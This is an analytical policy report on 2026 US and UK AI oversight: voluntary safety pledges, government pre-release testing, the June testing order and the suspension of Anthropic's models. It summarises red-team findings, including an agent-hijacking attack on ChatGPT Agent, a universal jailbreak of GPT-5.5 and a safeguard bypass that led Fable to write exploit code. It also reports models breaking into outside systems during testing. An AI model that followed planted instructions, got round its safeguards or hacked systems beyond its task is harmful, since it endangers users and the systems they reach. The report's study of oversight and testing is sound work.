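In April 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview caused concern in Washington. Reports followed that the White House was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release, and a day later the government announced new testing agreements. The White House then withdrew a draft order that asked for 90 days of early access. In June, Trump signed a voluntary order with the period reduced to 30 days.

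Much of this fits the bargaining model. Developers signed agreements when a mandate seemed possible, and the government asked for less once a mandate became less likely. The agreements also guaranteed the government some access, whereas a mandatory scheme might have failed in Congress or the courts.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies and officials rarely negotiate a testing agreement in a day, so the press reports are unlikely to have caused the new ones. Developers may have heard about the plans privately beforehand, so the threat could still have mattered. But the plans and the agreements could also have been separate responses to Mythos, with officials concluding that they needed more control and developers that they needed the government's help. CAISI had been testing models long before anyone reported a plan for mandatory review.

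The reduction from 90 days to 30 is hard to interpret for a different reason. Both numbers are the most the government would request, not what any developer provided. If the cost of waiting rose with the square of the number of days, as effort does in the example, a developer's limit would shrink to a third only if the chance of a mandate fell to a ninth of its earlier level. If the cost rose in proportion to the days, the chance would still have to fall to a third. Lobbying, or officials' worries about slowing American companies, could account for the shorter period without so large a fall in the threat.

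How much of a legal threat there was is also unclear. The bargaining model assumes a legislature that might act, but these drafts were executive orders, and binding regulations would have had to come from Congress, where AI bills had yet to become law. Developers that knew this may have thought a mandate unlikely from the start. They may have worried more about government contracts, especially after the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. If so, the sequence would illustrate the power of a dominant customer as much as the threat of regulation.

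OpenAI's call for mandatory testing fits the model least well, because in the simple version a developer never prefers a mandate to a cheaper voluntary deal. That version leaves out competition. A company may still benefit from a law that costs it 10 if the law costs its rivals more.

Developers' behavior after June 2026 should be better evidence of why they signed than the signatures themselves. The order's clause against mandatory licensing makes the threat of regulation less immediate. Developers that signed mainly to avoid a mandate now have a reason to offer later or narrower access to their next models, while those that value the government's findings do not. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if CAISI or the developers disclosed when each model arrived for testing and which safeguards were switched off.

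## Public safety pledges and how far companies have kept them

Public pledges are easier for outsiders to check than testing agreements, because companies publish their promises and anyone can compare these with what they later disclose. Frontier developers have signed three prominent pledges: with the White House in 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and with the White House again in September 2026.

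### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, sort the eight commitments under three headings:

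- Product safety. Companies would "red-team" their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour, and have outsiders do the same. They would also share information about risks with governments and with each other.
- System security. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities.
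- Public trust. They would help people recognise AI-generated content, report on their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the promises did not apply to a new model that was weaker than the best one available. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

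The White House appointed no one to monitor the companies and set no penalty for breaking a promise. The commitments remained in place after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the officials who had negotiated them had left office.

### Evidence of compliance by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on risks to society, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. The researchers searched the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and scored each company 1 on an indicator if they found sufficient evidence and 0 if they did not, which produced 480 scores. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so the scores depended on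 what each company chose to publish.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60 per cent. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. A selection effect could explain much of this, because the first signatories included the largest developers, which already had safety staff and published technical reports. Apple had signed less than six months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

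Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Of the 16 companies, all except Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored zero. A low score does not necessarily mean poor security, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and some of those that scored zero hardly develop models at all. Poor security would be alarming, since whoever steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

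A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly on them.

Wang and colleagues also cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because they have no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the pledge. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an automated one that covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so work of this kind could have counted towards a score. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would have to score companies before and after they signed and compare them with similar companies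 that did not sign.

The researchers recommend that future pledges define what counts as evidence, match the promises to each company's business, and require each signatory to report publicly on what it has done, for example after six months. These reports would at least distinguish companies that had not acted from those that had acted but not disclosed it, though someone outside the company would still have to verify them.

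### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. Nine of them had signed the White House commitments in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The other seven were xAI and six companies from outside the United States: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea) and Zhipu AI (China). Four more joined later, including Nvidia.

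The main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, each company would set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it considered intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that under such a framework, a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and, when a model reaches a threshold, applies the security measures it chose in advance.

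The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. No authority checks whether they do, and a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty. But the promise to publish a safety framework by a certain date is easy to verify. In December 2025, METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one. The 12 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, so the companies without a framework are mostly smaller developers or based outside the United States.

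A company can easily publish a framework, since it writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and can revise the document when a threshold becomes inconvenient. The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is the most demanding in the Seoul text. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept this promise, because they do not see the test results that would trigger it.

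Chinese developers have mostly made their pledges at home. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it did not publish the evaluations. It is therefore difficult for outsiders to check whether companies have kept the Chinese pledge, as it is with the American one.

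### The White House accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing, and some of the organisations affected never noticed, according to PYMNTS. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The idea came from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026), which cites reports in Semafor and Politico. He discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support among the other guests and, along with administration officials, helped shape the text.

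The signatories promised four layers of control but set no dates. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on some dates.

| Layer | Promise in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
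| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline without completing an audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

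The auditors may also apply different tests, because the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed. The signatories are to meet regularly and develop standards together, which could raise problems under competition law. Until they agree on standards, two companies could each report a successful audit even though the audits measured different things.

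Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives among the guests who did not sign. Their reasons are unclear. Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to object to safety pledges in general, since both signed such pledges in 2023 and again in Seoul. AMD mainly makes chips and may have thought that promises about training and deploying frontier models did not apply to it, although Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, did sign.

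The absence of some companies from the accord matters because its promises cover deployment as well as training. Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models through their cloud services, and many more companies deploy frontier models than train them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) left open whether those companies would adopt the accord.

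### A first step without penalties

Trump called the accord "morally binding". PYMNTS noted that it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

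The lack of a duty to publish is probably the more serious of the two gaps, because a broken pledge damages a company's reputation only if people learn about it. Under the accord, an auditor who finds that a developer's controls have failed reports to a committee of the developer's own board, and the board does not have to publish the report.

Zuckerberg defended the accord to reporters as a start and as something the whole industry could agree on. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said that the accord balances regulation with the latitude that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. The argument for latitude has some force while the science of testing is unsettled, because a law passed too early could require every company to use a poor test.

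But advocacy groups and some members of Congress also welcomed the 2023 commitments as a good first step, and three years later Congress had still not passed the legislation that was supposed to follow. AP reported that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before, and outside testing was among the 2023 commitments. The deadlines are better evidence for the defenders, since the signatories added them within ten weeks.

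Another defence of the promises is that Congress can turn them into law. The signatories accept that this "may make sense" over time. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said Congress would eventually need to legislate, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. Crowell & Moring found many of the same principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. If that bill passes, companies that already have auditors and board committees will find it easier to comply.

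The accord could also make a law less likely. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model of voluntary agreements, a company that acts early leaves the regulator with less to gain from legislation. Zuckerberg circulated the draft while calls for regulation were growing, which fits the model but does not establish a motive. A federal law was already unlikely. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed one and that Congress was at an impasse.

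### Broken promises as deception

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences under consumer law, as *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued four days after the first White House pledge. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business conduct, and the FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers, even if the promise was voluntary. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a claim, omission or practice is legally deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

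The FTC has used this power against numerous companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but a company that told customers it complied had to be telling the truth. The FTC also judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on an ordinary person, so careful wording does not always protect a company. But most of the agency's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to test how far this reasoning extends.

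The argument fits some of the accord's promises better than others. A company that says it has hired an independent auditor when it has not has made a false statement of fact. Deception would be much harder to prove if a company had promised to "aim" for a board meeting by 31 January and missed the date, or if its "robust" controls turned out to be weak. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank choosing an AI supplier may well care whether the supplier has been audited, but a person using a free chatbot may never have heard of the accord.

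Because precise promises are the easiest to enforce, companies that fear FTC enforcement have a reason to keep theirs vague or not to sign at all. Wang and colleagues' advice to make commitments specific would help the public judge companies, but it would also increase the legal risk of joining.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deception. The day after the accord was signed, the agency confirmed that it was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation had reportedly been under way for months, so the accord did not prompt it. Keith (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI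 Over Consumer Risks*.

The FTC seems unlikely to enforce the accord itself. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, and he may be reluctant to declare that an arrangement he helps run has failed. Duball noticed that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. State attorneys general have almost identical powers over deception and could bring their own cases.

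### What an auditor's independence depends on

Because the government does not inspect the companies under the accord, oversight depends largely on the external auditors. An auditor can be formally separate from a company and still rely on its staff for information. Suppose a safety researcher tells the auditor about a failed test, and the developer dismisses the researcher for breaching its confidentiality policy. The researcher replies that talking to the auditor was part of the job.

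Outsiders could not tell who was right without knowing exactly what the researcher had disclosed. A developer has secrets worth protecting, such as security weaknesses an attacker could use, and hiring an auditor does not permit every employee to disclose them. But in this example the developer both wrote the policy and decided whether the researcher had broken it.

An auditor needs more than the documents a company chooses to hand over. Engineers often know which tests their colleagues skipped or which results looked suspicious, but they will be less willing to say so if they think they could be fired for it. The auditor may then approve the controls without learning of these problems. A written agreement could reduce the problem by listing what staff may tell the auditor without asking permission, and by having someone other than their managers judge alleged breaches.

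Another weakness is that the company selects and pays its auditor under the accord. An auditor that expects to lose the contract after a critical report has a reason to soften it. The board committee could help if it appointed the auditor and approved any dismissal, instead of the executives whose work is under review. Its members would also need to be independent of those executives, and the accord's promise of an "independent" committee does not make clear who qualifies.

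An auditor also needs a way to warn people outside the company if its findings are ignored, which a confidentiality clause could prevent. It could insist on the right to publish a summary, or at least to announce that it has resigned and why. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring compared with the accord's call for external audits. Validation may help companies find a competent auditor, but the auditor will still depend on its contract for access to staff and permission to speak.

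## Government testing of models before release

Under the September accord, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. A government testing institute does not depend on developers for contracts, but it also needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, which it gets through a testing agreement.

### How an agreement comes about

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and each company also agreed to do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding,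 so either company could withhold its next model without breaking the law.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, along with the renegotiated terms for OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST described the agreements as flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do. But neither announcement gave a minimum period of access or a list of required tests, so outsiders cannot tell when a developer has fallen short.

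Later in May, the new announcement disappeared from the website. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed the executive order on AI testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models.

### What developers provide and who examines it

Evaluators need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that they can measure its dangerous capabilities. They also need the system as customers will use it, preferably with an explanation of how the safeguards work, so that they can test those safeguards.

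CAISI spent more than a year evaluating what OpenAI's models could do in hacking, chemistry, biology and other areas that matter to national security. In July 2025 it began to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic began by consulting with CAISI and later gave it access to models at various stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

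Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act. Older methods measured only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. An evaluator therefore needs a record of every step the agent took, which is more than a developer has to provide for a question-and-answer test.

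CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several US government agencies, who give regular feedback and can join evaluations. The weaknesses of a model whose developer signs with CAISI are therefore likely to become known beyond the Commerce Department. The developer also receives the findings, and in 2024 the centre planned to work closely with its British counterpart on this feedback. The public could read some of CAISI's assessments until June 2026.

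### What each side gains

Classified knowledge is the hardest government contribution to replace. A company may not know which details in a conversation about nuclear physics would help someone build a weapon, because much of that information is secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that flags dangerous conversations. Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations with Claude, according to its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The company also planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

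The government's specialist testers are easier to replace, since private firms and the developers' own staff do similar work. Even so, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company was cooperating partly because CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements its own testing (News Ghana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*).

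A developer can also use government testing to make its own safety claims more credible. When Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that a suspended model would return to the market, it told customers that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Customers had to rely on the company's account because CAISI had by then stopped publishing its assessments.

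In return, the developer offers access to its models and, increasingly, staff and computing power. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside evaluators, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. Small institutes need this help, but it makes their evaluators depend on the developer for staff and computing power as well as for the model.

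### Fixing what testers find

The best-documented American case is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team found two security vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not exploit them because of the product's other protections. The team then combined the vulnerabilities with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI follows as if they came from the user. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

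CAISI had early access to the product, but its team attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. The case is good evidence that government testers can find problems a developer has missed and that the developer will act on them, but it is weaker evidence for testing before release.

OpenAI also had a strong reason to fix the vulnerability, which could have exposed its customers, and the fix did not delay a launch. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of a developer's commitment, and there is no public record of CAISI making such a finding.

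CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations, about two a month between the first agreements and May 2026, including assessments made after release. This figure does not measure how often testing changes a product, and a count of the problems found and fixed would be more informative. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the centre's work had led to security improvements at both companies, but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details.

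### The procedure in the June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second route to government testing and put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of it. They had 60 days to set it up and had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

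Section 3 of the text from the White House sets out the procedure:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and others.
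3. The developer gives the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which use the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no period between those two releases, so the government could have more than 30 days to find problems before general release, or hardly any time.

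The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may have to ask whether its model qualifies. But a company that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

The bar on licensing in section 3 applies only to that section. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The White House's *Fact Sheet*, a summary issued the same day, omitted those three words, which made the bar appear to cover the whole order. Neither version repeals any other law, and a later section of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

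### Two disrupted launches in June 2026

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

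Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

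Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. This claim rests on Anthropic's own testing, and the company had a commercial interest in the result. The episode shows that a model can pass weeks of government testing and still leave the market within days of launch.

On 26 June, OpenAI said that it was postponing the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and starting with a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one individually. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The general launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after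 the limited one.

A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and told Axios that companies alone decide when to release their models. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's model off the market, and it said that a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters story, reported that the company did not want this level of government oversight to become permanent. GPT-5.6 was delayed for testing, but neither side has disclosed whether the extra tests found anything, so there is no documented evidence that the results caused any of the delay.

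### The unpublished framework of August 2026

OpenAI's launch came before the agencies had worked out how the June order would operate. The agencies finished on time, and on 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The White House framework sets out voluntary tests of whether an AI model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose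 what the tests measure or when companies would start using them. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and hostile governments could learn what the NSA worries about. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the document. The government could disclose how long it usually keeps a model, who makes the final decision on trusted partners, and what happens if a developer disputes a result, without revealing any test questions. Three developers that the framework will cover have seen a draft, so secrecy mainly affects the people who might have pointed out where the terms were too lenient.

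### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on negotiated access and has no direct regulatory powers, but it has obtained some of the deepest access that any developer has publicly described. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, and the internal rules on what counts as misuse. AISI could also read the step-by-step reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testing could continue.

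Teams from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, its policy enforcement and its classifier training. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credited the access to non-public tools and safeguard details that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided.

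This is closer to committed cooperation than anything in the public record of CAISI's agreements. OpenAI disclosed information that would be valuable to an attacker and had engineers prepare special configurations for the testers. But it was free to choose the subject, and a developer may be more open about protections it is proud of, or a danger it badly wants to avoid, than about a weakness that would embarrass it.

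In a later test, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had selected. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

AISI has a larger budget than CAISI and, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, more than three times the staff. OpenAI's safety reports for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These resources probably explain part of the difference. But developers may also be unable to publish what CAISI finds in classified tests, so the reports could understate CAISI's work.

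### Withdrawal and limited time

A developer that has given a government generous access to its models can later withhold it. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development. A year later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without first letting AISI test it. The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone, since the company had said in June that it was coordinating with the US government on access for international partners. In either case, AISI could not require access, so it lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch, when they are easiest to change.

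Even willing developers give testers only limited time. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20,000 attempts to break a model's safeguards succeeds, and that evaluators can make 5,000 attempts in 15 days. The evaluators would have a 78 per cent chance of finding no successful attack. Doubling the period to 30 days would reduce that to 61 per cent. If users make 100,000 attempts a day after release, one will succeed about every five hours on average.

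Real testers do better than this because they choose their attacks skillfully and, with deep access, can see where a safeguard is weak. The example still shows why a clean result from a short test gives little information about rare failures, and why access after release matters. CAISI's agreements provide for both deep access and access after release.

### Testing without the power to stop a release

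Neither institute can stop a launch, but the US government evidently can, at least for a time, and officials used that power in June. Transformer reported that CAISI appears to have tested Fable days before the suspension, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. The White House's chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

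Export controls are also an awkward substitute for a safety law. Congress designed them for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, but a frontier model can stay on American servers and answer questions from users anywhere. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described the legal authority for applying them this way as unsettled. According to Anthropic, the letter that suspended Fable gave no details of the security concern. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

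When Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the export controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic made these promises after the public had been unable to use its new model for more than two weeks. The promises may well lead to better testing, but they are poor evidence of what a developer would offer voluntarily.

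### Secrecy and independence

CAISI's public assessments ended in June 2026, when administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing while agencies carried out the new order. As a civilian body, it had been able to share its findings with outside researchers. Analysts told Hindustan Times that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

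Cairncross's influence over the centre has since grown. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press described informal reporting to the White House, which is consistent with this plan.

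Closeness to political leaders can be useful, because findings cannot stop a dangerous release if they never reach a decision-maker. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI, and Transformer counted such links among the reasons for the institute's influence. The risk of political distortion is greater at CAISSI because it cannot publish. If an official softened a report to please a developer, or exaggerated one to punish it, nobody outside the government could compare the official version with what the evaluators wrote.

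Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outside firms. One answer is that a developer cannot dismiss a government institute as it can a firm it has hired. However, the developer can still refuse to give the institute its next model, and the White House can replace the institute's director.

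The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would establish the centre in law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST and have more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that the centre would then do much the same work as now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

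## Pressure through contracts and official favour

A government without an AI safety law can still put a developer at a disadvantage for refusing a request. It buys software, decides which suppliers are too risky for military work, influences which customers get a new model first, and can invite chief executives to the White House.

### Four kinds of pressure

Purchasing conditions are the most ordinary form of this pressure. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier must then either stop forbidding particular military uses or lose the contract. Courts rarely make an agency buy from anyone, but contractors keep some free speech rights. If an agency ends a contract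 because the supplier criticised the agency, a judge weighs the supplier's right to speak against the agency's need to work efficiently.

A security designation can harm a company much more, because it also restricts the government's other suppliers. The Pentagon can declare a company a supply chain risk under a 2010 law or the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The company can challenge either decision in court, although judges defer to officials on national security. Under the 2018 law, it has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

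Officials who control early access can reduce a developer's sales by delaying its model while rivals keep selling. A business they leave off the list of trusted partners gets the model later than its competitors. After the government vetted the first users of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's Sam Altman said extensive testing was not a bad idea but he disliked "the government picking the customers", Reuters reported.

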